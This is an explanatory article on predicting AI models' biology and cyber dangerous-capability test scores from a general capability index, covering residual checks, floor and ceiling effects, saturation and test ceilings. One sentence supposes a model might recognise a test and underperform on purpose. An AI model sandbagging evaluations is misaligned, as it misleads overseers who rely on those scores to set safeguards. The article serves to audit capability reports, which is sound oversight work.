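# Predicting dangerous-capability test scores from general trends: floors, ceilings and jumps

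## How a general index is used to check a reported score

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a large AI model has abilities that would help someone cause serious harm, mainly in biology and cyber attack. The company that developed the model usually runs the test, and the public usually sees one number, such as 43% of questions answered correctly or 12 of 40 puzzles solved.

An outsider who cannot repeat the test can still check whether the reported score is plausible. Models that are good at mathematics, programming and science questions tend to be good at biology and cyber tasks too, so an outsider can roughly predict a model's score from its results on other tests. A reported score far from the prediction needs explaining. Making the comparison exact requires a general capability index, a single number for each model estimated from its scores on many different tests. Epoch AI, a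 research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes the well-documented Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An index point is one point on the ECI scale.

### What the tests contain

The simplest biology tests are multiple-choice exams on subjects such as virology and genetics. They measure what a model can recall or work out on paper. Protocol troubleshooting is closer to laboratory work. The model gets a written procedure and a description of an experiment that failed, and has to find the mistake. Biologists often learn how to spot such mistakes at the bench and never write it down, so textbooks are less help.

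In cyber security, many tests consist of capture-the-flag puzzles, which human hackers also use for training and competition. The puzzle's designer plants a weakness in a program or website and hides a short string of text behind it, and the solver has to find the string. Other tests have the model build an exploit, a piece of code or input that turns a weakness into control over a program. Some go further and simulate an attack on a network. In the *Cyber Weapon Index*, from the American consultancy Booz Allen, the model controls an attacking machine by itself, without a menu of ready-made tools. Half of its score depends on how far it gets through an intrusion, from first access to full administrator control, and half on finding weaknesses in software without seeing the source code.

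These formats behave differently at the bottom of the scale. A model that guesses scores about 25% on four-option questions and zero on a puzzle with a hidden string. A model that gets nine-tenths of the way through such a puzzle also scores zero, but it can get credit for each stage it completes in a staged attack.

### Why predict a score that the developer has published

Developers have a stake in these results. Many have published frameworks that tie safeguards to capability thresholds, and they determine for themselves whether a model has reached one. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes this practice for cyber risk. A high score can add safeguards and narrow a release that would otherwise go ahead as planned, so the worrying error is a score that is too low.

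An understated report gives a score lower than the model would reach if fully tested. Concealment is one possible reason. Another is that the developer put little effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time. The testers may also have marked the model's refusals as wrong answers, or the model might have recognised the test and underperformed on purpose.

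Rerunning a test would be better than predicting its score, but outsiders often can't. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Testers of the open version run into those safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the benchmarking company Vals AI reported frequent refusals on tasks close to biology and cyber security. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators who tested the earlier Fable 5 through the programming interface met outright refusals and had to either retry the prompt on another model, Claude Opus 4.8, or count the task as failed. They could not evaluate Mythos 5 at all because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

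This affects general tests too, though to a limited degree. On the general index run by Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, Fable 5 handed over roughly 8% of the tasks to Opus 4.8. An outsider may therefore be able to estimate a model's overall capability fairly well but be unable to run the one test in dispute.

### The four steps

1. *Estimate general capability.* Collect the model's scores on many general tests and reduce them to one index value. The disputed score has to stay out of this estimate, or an understatement would pull down the very prediction that should expose it.
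2. *Map it to an expected score.* Plot earlier models' results on the dangerous-capability test against their index values, fit a curve, and read off its height at the new model's value.
3. *Take the residual.* This is the reported score minus the predicted score. A negative residual means that the model did worse than its general capability suggests.
4. *Flag the report if the residual is too large.* A flag (no relation to the puzzles) is a decision to treat a report as anomalous because its residual lies outside a range set in advance. It justifies questions to the developer and proves nothing by itself.

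### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind the ECI. They assume that one number, $C$, sums up a model's capability, and that two numbers describe a test: its difficulty $D$ and its slope $\alpha$. The expected score is then

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha[C - D]) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, the usual example of a sigmoid: an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The difficulty is the index value at which the expected score is halfway up its range, so a model with $C = D$ should get 50%. The slope fixes how steeply the score rises there. The equation comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams, though the ECI applies it to whole tests where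 the testers apply it to single questions.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests that share a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a general index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an index of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

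Nobody can observe $C$, $D$ or $\alpha$ directly, so the fit estimates them together from the available scores. This works as long as enough models have taken enough of the same tests, even though the fit estimates a model's capability from the difficulty of the tests it passes and a test's difficulty from the capability of the models that pass it. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used least squares, in which a computer adjusts the estimates to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

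The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves $C - D$ unchanged, and halving them all while doubling the slopes leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. An ECI value therefore has meaning only in comparison with other models, and the scale has no maximum.

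Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter, with their probabilities, instead of a single best value. Epoch publishes the average of each model's range, along with a 90% credible interval. In Epoch AI's table from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The two anchors have no interval because Epoch fixes their values. To be included in the fit, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where a test can still separate models.

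The Bayesian version also includes an explicit estimate of how much scores scatter around the curve. If $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ the scatter (the standard deviation) of test $b$ at an expected score of 50%, then

$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

If a test has a scatter of 10 percentage points in the middle of its score range, this gives a scatter of about 4 points at an expected score of 5% or 95%. A residual of −8 points is unremarkable in the middle of the range but rather large near the ends.

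Before fitting the index, Epoch rescales multiple-choice results so that pure guessing counts as zero, which turns 50% on a four-option test into 33%. If it knows that some of a test's answer keys are wrong, it rescales the highest attainable score to one. It also takes each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes these adjustments and covers 59 tests and 264 models. One of the tests is Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles for which developers reported their own scores. Checking a Cybench result against the ECI would require refitting the index without Cybench.

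Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, a record. The frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without reasoning training had gained 6 points a year. Adding 14 points a year from GPT-5 gives about 168 for November 2026, so the newest model is above that trend. This does not by itself invalidate the check, because the prediction depends on the model's own index value, not the date. However, the prediction now falls in a range where there are few or no earlier models to establish the shape of the curve.

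### A check with numbers

Suppose a cyber test has a difficulty of 160, a slope of 0.10 and a scatter of 10 percentage points in the middle of its score range. A developer reports 35% for a new model whose index value is 162.5, with the same uncertainty as Claude Fable 5's. The equation gives an expected score of 56%, so the residual is −21 points.

Is that too much? The test's own scatter contributes a standard deviation of about 10 points at this level, and the uncertain index value contributes about 5; together they make about 11. A rule that flags the lowest 5% of residuals would draw the line near −18 and flag the report. A rule of two standard deviations would draw it at −22 and let the report pass. Both rules are defensible, and the outsider has to choose before seeing the score. (The sum also treats the test's difficulty and slope as known exactly. In practice they are estimates too,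 and the true range is wider.)

The curve predicts a score of 35% for a model at about 153.8 on the index, nearly 9 points below the tested model. That gap is equivalent to more than seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

A flag in such a case may still have an innocent cause, such as a laboratory's specialisation. Ho and colleagues' curve underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and overpredicted Gemini 2.0 Flash's, although nobody had understated a score. On GeoBench, which relies on images, Gemini models scored above their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs, again without any understatement. For tests with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted on average for 71% of the variation between models, and for 81% where there were more than 40 scores. Those are good figures, but the fit had already used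 the scores it was predicting, and a new dangerous-capability test may have far fewer scores. A narrower index, such as the Cyber ECI that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber tests, should be less affected by specialisation.

The index value can also be too high. Developers can tune a model to popular tests, and Epoch warns that this leads it to overestimate some models, with some evidence that the problem is worse for open-weight models (those anyone can download). An inflated index value raises the expected score, which makes an honest biology result look suspiciously low. A quick test run can also produce a low result. The ECI uses a model's best result across settings, so a cyber score from a run with little computing time will fall short of the prediction. That score does understate the model's capability, but an outsider who knows the settings can explain the shortfall without suspecting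 anyone.

### Floors, ceilings and jumps

All of this used a test in the middle of its range, but the curve flattens near the ends. Scores can bunch at the lowest possible value (a floor effect), which makes weak and very weak models look alike, or at the highest (a ceiling effect), which does the same for strong and very strong models.

Both terms come from psychological and medical testing. If a memory test is easy enough for patients with dementia, nearly every healthy adult gets full marks, so a doctor cannot use it to notice the first slight decline. On a mobility questionnaire whose easiest item is climbing stairs, every bedridden patient gets the lowest score, including those who are getting better.

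Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the cyber test ExploitBench, so a stronger successor can only tie with it. A test's floor can also be above 0% and its ceiling below 100%. Guessing raises the floor of a multiple-choice test, and errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers lowered their ceiling to 57%.

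A test is saturated when the best models score near its attainable maximum and can no longer be told apart, as has happened to several biology tests. Epoch AI finds that tests tend to saturate within one to three years. With the frontier advancing 14 index points a year, the slopes above imply that the best score rises from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, and in two and a half years on one as shallow as WeirdML.

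A jump is a rise in score between successive models that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted. A jump can hide an understated score. If the curve predicts 20% for a model that could reach 70%, and the developer reports 25%, the residual is slightly positive, so no rule that looks for low scores will flag it.

In the numerical example, the same understatement produces a much smaller gap at the flat ends of the curve. Suppose the developer still understates the same model's capability by nearly 9 index points, and only the test changes. With a difficulty of 190, the expected score is 6% and the understated one is about 3%; even a reported zero would fall only 6 points short. With a difficulty of 130, the expected score is 96% and the understated one is about 92%. The gap shrinks from 21 points to between 3 and 5, too little to flag under either rule. A test's residual is therefore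 informative only over a limited range of capability.

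## How much a score says about capability at different levels

An outsider who checks a biology or cyber report wants to know how capable the model is, and the score is only evidence of that. Every score contains some error, from luck on individual tasks or peculiarities of the model. An error of 5 percentage points hardly changes the implied capability in the middle of the curve, but near the top or bottom it can amount to most of a year's progress at the frontier.

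*Test information* is the statistical measure of how precisely we can estimate capability from a score. It depends on the level of capability as well as the test, so a test that is very informative about this year's models can be nearly useless for next year's.

### The steepness of the curve

Let $p$ be the expected score (the $\mu$ of Epoch's scatter formula) and let $z = \alpha(C - D)$, so that the logistic curve reads $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Differentiating gives

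$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} \cdot \frac{e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}} = p(1-p)$$

because the first fraction is $p$ and the second is $1-p$. Each index point adds $\alpha$ to $z$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dC} = \alpha\,p(1-p)$$

The slope parameter $\alpha$ is fixed for the whole test, but the actual steepness changes along the curve. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%, and it has the same values at 5% and 1%. To get from an error in the score to an error in capability, divide by the steepness:

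$$\text{error in } C \approx \frac{\text{error in score}}{\alpha\,p(1-p)}$$

So a percentage point is worth about five times as much capability at 95% as at 50%, and 25 times as much at 99%.

Part of the error in the score is sampling noise, the luck that comes with a limited number of tasks. If a model solves each of $n$ equally hard tasks with probability $p$, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing that by the steepness gives the standard error of the capability estimate, and test information is one over its square:

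$$\text{SE}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} \qquad I(C) = n\,\alpha^2\,p(1-p)$$

Capability estimates get worse as scores approach the floor or ceiling of a test. Chance affects scores less there, since a model that solves almost everything has little room to vary, but the curve relating score to capability flattens faster than the chance variation shrinks.

### An illustrative test with 40 tasks

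The table describes an imaginary cyber test with 40 equally hard tasks, a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 per index point. Its last three columns give the standard error of capability, in index points, under three assumptions about the error in the score.

| Model's index value | Expected score | Sampling noise only | With a constant 8-point scatter | With a scatter that shrinks towards the ends |
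|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 155 | 73% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 160 | 88% | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 165 | 95% | 3.7 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| 170 | 98% | 5.9 | 23.4 | 8.5 |

The curve is symmetrical, so a model at 130 has the same errors as one at 170. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 1.6 points is about six weeks of progress and 5.9 points is five months.

Individual tasks show the same thing. A model that solves 21 tasks instead of 20 raises its implied index value by half a point. Going from 38 to 39 raises it by 3.6 points. The step from 39 to 40 sends it to infinity, because no finite capability gives an expected score of 100%. (The standard errors in the bottom rows are therefore rough. The real uncertainty there is lopsided, with a long tail on the far side.)

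A longer test reduces sampling noise. A test would need about 570 tasks to measure capability as precisely at level 170 as 40 tasks do at level 150. That is possible in principle, but a lot of work when each task is a hand-built hacking puzzle.

Adding tasks doesn't reduce the other kind of error, which arises because models with the same general capability differ in what they are good at. Some are unusually weak at cyber work, for example. The fourth column adds this variation, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points everywhere on the curve. It makes little difference in the middle, but at an index of 170 it quadruples the error to 23 index points, or twenty months of progress. Nearly all of that error would remain on a test with infinitely many tasks.

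The assumed error of 8 points, which excludes sampling noise, is about right. Ho and colleagues' fit had a mean squared error of 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points across all their tests, including sampling noise.

Keeping the scatter constant is less realistic, because a model with an expected score of 98% can't score 8 points higher. The last column instead uses Epoch's formula, which gives the same 8 points of scatter at a score of 50% and less towards the ends. This reduces the error at 170 to 8.5 points, still nearly four times the error at 150. An outsider's estimate at the ends therefore depends heavily on an assumption about scatter that hardly matters in the middle. A new test also usually has the fewest useful data points at the ends to check that assumption.

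### A test as a sensor

A capability test score is a measurement with an error bar, and the error is larger near the bottom and top of the test's range than in the middle. Similarly, a kitchen scale works well for flour but is useless for a grain of rice or a sofa.

A simple fit to Epoch's public scores, assuming constant scatter, gives error bars for Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems. A score of 50% implies an index value of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. These values correspond to a slope of about 0.2 and a scatter of about 4 percentage points. Tier 4 therefore measures capability more accurately than the imaginary cyber test, but it also becomes less accurate as scores approach 100%.

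The second error bar is probably too wide, because real scores vary less near the ends of the range than in the middle. Using Epoch's formula for the scatter would shrink the 4 points to about 1.7. The fit is a toy model, best suited to scores in the middle of the range.

The slope determines how wide that range is. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI is much steeper. If scores on both tests had a constant scatter of 8 points, an ARC-AGI score would locate a model at the midpoint to within 1.5 index points, and a WeirdML score to within 4. For a model 20 index points above the midpoint, the errors would be 26 index points on ARC-AGI and 7 on WeirdML. WeirdML becomes the more precise measure about 11 index points from the midpoint, and the frontier advances that far in less than ten months.

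A test's designer can influence how precisely it measures capability at different levels. If a thousand questions are equally difficult, the score rises steeply with capability over a narrow range and measures capability precisely there. If they range from easy to very hard, the score rises more gradually and gives some information about almost any model, but few questions fall at any one level. The second design is well suited to checking developers' reports, because nobody knows in advance how capable the next model will be.

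### Models with the same index value

Models with nearly the same index value can have widely different scores in the middle of a test's range but similar scores near its floor. Epoch AI has released a table of scores from an earlier version of the index, with models up to September 2025. Eight entries have index values between 138.0 and 138.6, a practically negligible difference. Their scores on the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam modelled on an American school mathematics competition, range from 36% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking) to 73% (an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash). Six of the eight also have scores on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, ranging from 4% to 8%.

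These models scored close to the floor on FrontierMath, so their scores had almost no room to differ, and none was more than 3 points from the average. The index therefore appears to predict FrontierMath much better than it predicts the exam, where it misses by up to 22 points.

Index points allow a fairer comparison. Neighbouring entries in the table suggest a slope of roughly 0.2 for the exam and 0.15 for FrontierMath. On those slopes, the range from 36% to 73% corresponds to about 8 index points, and the range from 4% to 8% to about 5. The exam's range is therefore less than twice as wide in implied capability, though it is about nine times as wide in score. Small residuals near a floor mostly reflect the test's insensitivity, and an outsider shouldn't mistake them for good prediction.

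The table also lists some models both with and without extended thinking, the reasoning mode of Claude models, so comparing the two is close to an experiment on understated scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on the exam without extended thinking and 58% with the largest thinking budget. On FrontierMath it scored 3% both times. A developer who left extended thinking off would have understated the model's exam score by 36 points but reported the same FrontierMath score to the nearest percent. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 40% to 69% on the exam and from 6% to 7% on FrontierMath.

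(Epoch's chart of these expected scores has a shaded 90% band, which is easy to misread. Epoch drew random samples from the data, refitted the model to each and recorded how much the *expected* score moved. Individual models can fall outside the band without being unusual, so an outsider who used it as the range for flags would flag far too many honest reports.)

### How well one index predicts a single test

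Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on tests with more than 25 scores (an average $R^2$ of 0.71). The remaining 29% of the variance still leaves residuals with a standard deviation 54% as large as that of the scores. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical miss is about 13 points. For tests with more than 40 scores, where the average $R^2$ was 0.81, the typical miss is about 11 points with the same spread.

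$R^2$ can also mislead near a floor, but by making predictions look worse than they are, whereas raw residuals make them look better. When nearly all the scores are low, they vary so little that even tiny misses can produce a low $R^2$. In Ho and colleagues' data, most scores on Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag puzzles, were bunched at the low end. A small typical miss or a low $R^2$ on scores like those would be weak evidence of how well the index predicts cyber ability.

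Rank correlation, another common measure, compares only the order in which two tests rank models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, and of 0.90 between single tests and the ECI, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. The 0.90 figure is partly circular because the ECI includes those same tests.

Both figures also depend on how different the models are. If one test covers everything from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, almost any other test of the same models will rank them in the same order, because they differ so much in capability. Epoch warns that rankings might differ more between tests that include only recent models. The check on a developer's report is closer to this harder case, because it compares a new model with others of similar strength. A correlation measured across six years of progress is weak evidence that the index can separate such models.

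### Specialisation

The index misses some systematic differences between models. Ho and colleagues took the opposite residuals of Claude and Gemini models on programming and image tests as weak evidence that the laboratories optimise for different things. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for this pattern using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of test scores that capture the most variation between models.

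The first component captured about half the variance and gave every major test a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second was borderline significant compared with random data. It gave positive weights to tests where a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains its name. A check based only on the general index would therefore tend to give Claude models positive residuals on the first group of tests and negative residuals on the second, even if nobody misreported anything.

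There are two possible explanations for why general capability accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. One underlying ability might drive them all, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or many separate abilities might rise together because customers want them all and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, though Epoch AI takes the second component as a bit of evidence for separate abilities.

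If one ability drives all the scores, a low score on a dangerous-capability test such as virology is suspicious when the model is excellent at mathematics. If the abilities are separate, a developer that had simply put less work into biology would get a low score that reflected its model's real ability, and the check would still flag it. Cyber tests are probably less exposed to this problem than biology tests, because cyber skills overlap with the programming that every large developer is working on, but the component analysis doesn't test this directly.

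*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) raises further doubt about what the general factor is. In results from a public leaderboard of open models, the dominant factor in the scores seemed to be a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that separated size from capabilities, with size influencing capabilities and capabilities influencing scores, was better at predicting scores on tests that weren't used to fit it. A disputed biology or cyber test would be left out of the fit in the same way. It is hard to check whether the finding applies to commercial models because their developers mostly don't publish model sizes.

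### Biology and cyber tests

There is older evidence that hazardous knowledge closely follows general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many AI safety tests actually measure general capability. They combined the results of twelve general tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, again using the first principal component. They then computed the rank correlation between that score and each safety test.

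One of these was WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Its correlations with general capability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cyber security. They are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer. More capable models nearly always knew more of the hazardous material. The biology and cyber security questions followed general capability more closely than GPQA, a set of graduate science questions that was also left out of the capability score and had a correlation of 77.7%.

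The result supports the basic idea of the check, but the conditions made agreement likely. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any two tests would agree across a range that wide. WMDP also measures knowledge, as did most of the twelve general tests, including a medical exam. A model that knows a lot about viruses may still be bad at working out why an experiment failed.

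Newer data suggest that this distinction is real. A statistical model with four skills instead of one groups the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry with GPQA and FrontierMath under scientific knowledge, and puts long tasks that an AI model carries out step by step under a separate skill. The four-skill version also predicts held-out scores better than a single index does. But it is fragile, because scores are available for only about 6% of model-test pairs, and repeated runs find different skills unless extra assumptions are added. Still, it gives a reason to expect larger residuals on a hands-on troubleshooting or hacking test than on an exam, even when the same general index is used to predict both.

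For cyber security, an outsider can use a closer comparison. The general ECI contains almost no cyber tests, so the Cyber ECI adds 34 of them to the fit, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes (Epoch's June 2026 analysis used about fifteen). The two indices have comparable scales. A model with a general value of 155 and a cyber value of 160 does as well on cyber tests as a model with a general value of 160 would be expected to. The five-point gap measures the model's specialisation in cyber. It doesn't shrink merely because one test is near its floor, although the estimate gets noisier if most of them are.

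Epoch AI scales every domain version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so comparing the two can't show whether cyber ability across the field is growing faster than general ability. The comparison can still show when one developer's models fall behind in cyber work after keeping up before, which is the purpose of the check. The other domain versions cover mathematics and software engineering but not biology, so an outsider who doubts a biology score has to start from the general index and allow for a wider range of honest results.

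## Ceilings: tests that fill up

A score becomes gradually less informative as it nears the top of a test, so there is no obvious point at which to call the test saturated. Matching human experts, which some people use as the threshold, is a poor criterion for checking reports because models that all beat the experts may still differ widely from each other. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses two conditions that don't involve human scores. The top models' scores must be too close together to distinguish statistically, and they must be near the highest score that models can reach on the test.

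Akhtar and colleagues call a test stagnated if the top scores are close together but well below the ceiling. Suppose the five best models all score about 30%. They may share a weakness, or the scoring may be too noisy to separate them, but a new kind of model could still score higher. An outsider who predicts scores can therefore still be surprised by an upward jump on a stagnated test, but not on a saturated one.

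### A saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues also give each test a saturation index between 0 and 1. They take the scores of its five best models, $s_1$ down to $s_5$, as fractions, and estimate the noise in a score $s$ on a test with $n$ questions. They then divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the noise in that gap, and convert the ratio $R$ into the index $S$:

$$\text{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{\sqrt{n}}} \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\text{SE}(s_1)^2 + \text{SE}(s_5)^2}} \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

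They call an index from 0.7 to 0.9 high and one above 0.9 very high. If the top five scores on a 400-question test run from 92% down to 88%, the noise in the gap is 9.5 percentage points, $R$ is 0.42 and the index is 0.84.

That is a lot of noise for 400 questions. The usual formula, which divides by $n$, would give about 2 points. Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$, which treats 400 questions as if there were only 20. Their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would hardly ever count as saturated under the usual formula.

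There is no particular reason to use the square root, but some discount is reasonable. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model attacked an old version of Firefox 250 times. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic learned much less from the 250 trials than it would have from 250 unrelated tasks.

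The index depends heavily on this choice. Counting all 400 questions in the example lowers it from 0.84 to 0.03, and ignoring the number of questions raises it to 0.99. When Akhtar and colleagues tried these two alternatives on their 60 tests, only 18% and 23% of the tests stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking of the tests hardly changed, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. The index is therefore a decent way to rank tests by saturation but a poor way to count the saturated ones. With the square root, 29 of the 60 tests have a high or very high index, including 14 with a very high one.

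The formula also has no term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. Top scores from 12% down to 8% give exactly the same index as scores from 92% down to 88%. A new hacking test on which every model scores close to zero could look badly saturated. (Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores.)

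A test's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when all the properties were analysed together. About 43% of tests less than two years old were saturated, against 55% of those older than five years, though the age trend was not statistically significant by itself. The effect of size is partly an artefact of the index, which automatically falls as $n$ grows. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with free answers, and tests with questions built from templates were no more saturated than others. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample contained only four private tests. Expert-written tests seemed to resist saturation better than others of similar age.

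### Scores that nobody can reach

Even a perfect model would score below 100% on many tests, because some questions are faulty and some tasks are impossible. Epoch AI had to estimate these ceilings for its cyber index.

CyberGym consists of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in real software. The model gets a description of each vulnerability and has to write code that uses it to crash the program. Epoch found that about 5% of the descriptions weren't specific enough, so it set the ceiling at 95%. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities and is harder because the model has to run code of its choice on the target. Its designers didn't select only vulnerabilities that allow this. They told Epoch privately that an estimated 60–70% do, so Epoch set the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 successes.

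Epoch suspects that even 95% is too high a ceiling for CyberGym. A crash counts only if it comes from the weakness in the description, but the prompt doesn't make this very clear. Anthropic has reported that frontier models crash the program more than 95% of the time when crashes from any weakness count. Some failures therefore happen because the model misunderstands the rules, and a model with better hacking skills could fail in the same way.

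To include a ceiling $c$ in a prediction, multiply the logistic curve by it:

$$\text{score} = c\,\sigma(\alpha[C - D])$$

Leaving out the ceiling can make an honest report look dishonest. Suppose a test has a ceiling of 65%, a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2, but an outsider assumes that the ceiling is 100%. Earlier models with index values of 140, 145 and 150 scored 3%, 8% and 17%. An ordinary logistic curve fits all three scores to within a fraction of a point, so nothing seems wrong. For a new model at 165, the curve predicts 77%, which no model could reach because it is above the ceiling. The new model's true expected score is 57%, so the outsider would flag a 20-point shortfall that comes entirely from impossible tasks.

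If the outsider sets the ceiling too low, the prediction will tend to be too low near the top, and an understated score can pass. Epoch reports that its cyber results didn't depend on ExploitGym's exact ceiling as long as it was at least 50%. That is reassuring about models already on the index, but less so about predictions for the next model, as the example shows.

Small errors in the estimated ceiling matter more when scores are already high. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, which is 87% of Epoch's ceiling. If the real ceiling were 85%, the same score would be 98% of it. On a test with a slope of 0.2, the difference between 87% and 98% of the ceiling is 9 index points.

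Errors in marking also lower the ceiling. Anthropic found that it had marked some correct solutions on Cybench as wrong, and warned that its corrected scores might not match earlier ones.

Refusals can put a ceiling on a single model's score. SecureBio, an organisation that writes and runs biosecurity tests, found that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, the model can't score above 65%, even if it could answer every question correctly. Testers can leave out the refused questions instead, but then the score is based on a different set of questions from other models' scores.

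### The biology record

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight developers. Automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

WMDP's 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions resemble a science quiz. LAB-Bench covers the work of a research assistant, such as reading figures and manipulating DNA sequences. In its ProtocolQA part, the model has to spot a mistake that the designers planted in a published procedure. The VCT's questions are about troubleshooting experiments in a virology laboratory, and many include images. They are meant to be practical questions whose answers nobody could find on the internet.

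In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology tests. By mid-2025, they were clearly above the experts and close to full marks on most of these tests, according to data that Ho and Berg took largely from a 2025 study by Justen. Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, with the VCT as the exception. In December 2025, Cai, a SecureBio researcher, called many biology tests "pretty much saturated" in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

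On the VCT, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. At its launch in 2025, as *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. The scores since then come from Anthropic for the Claude models and from SecureBio for the GPT models:

| Date | Model | VCT score |
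|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% |

It is unclear whether the VCT has reached its ceiling. OpenAI's models gained only about 10 points in 14 months. If their general capability rose at the frontier's recent pace, that implies a slope of about 0.025, less than a third of the slope of WeirdML, which is itself a shallow test. A ceiling near 60% would also explain the scores, with a slope of about 0.07, close to WeirdML's. Alternatively, the developers may have improved their models less in virology than in other areas. An outsider needs to know which explanation is right to predict the next VCT score, but a handful of scores from different testers can't settle this.

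The saturation index doesn't help here. Calculated from the best and worst of the four 2026 scores and the 322 questions SecureBio counts in the test, the index is 0.74 (high), but it is 0.005 (very low) if all the questions count in full.

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the VCT, so the experts' results can no longer indicate how much higher models could score. Thresholds based on human scores can also stop distinguishing between models long before the test does. Anthropic treats a VCT score of 22.1% or more as a sign of notable capability, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than twice that.

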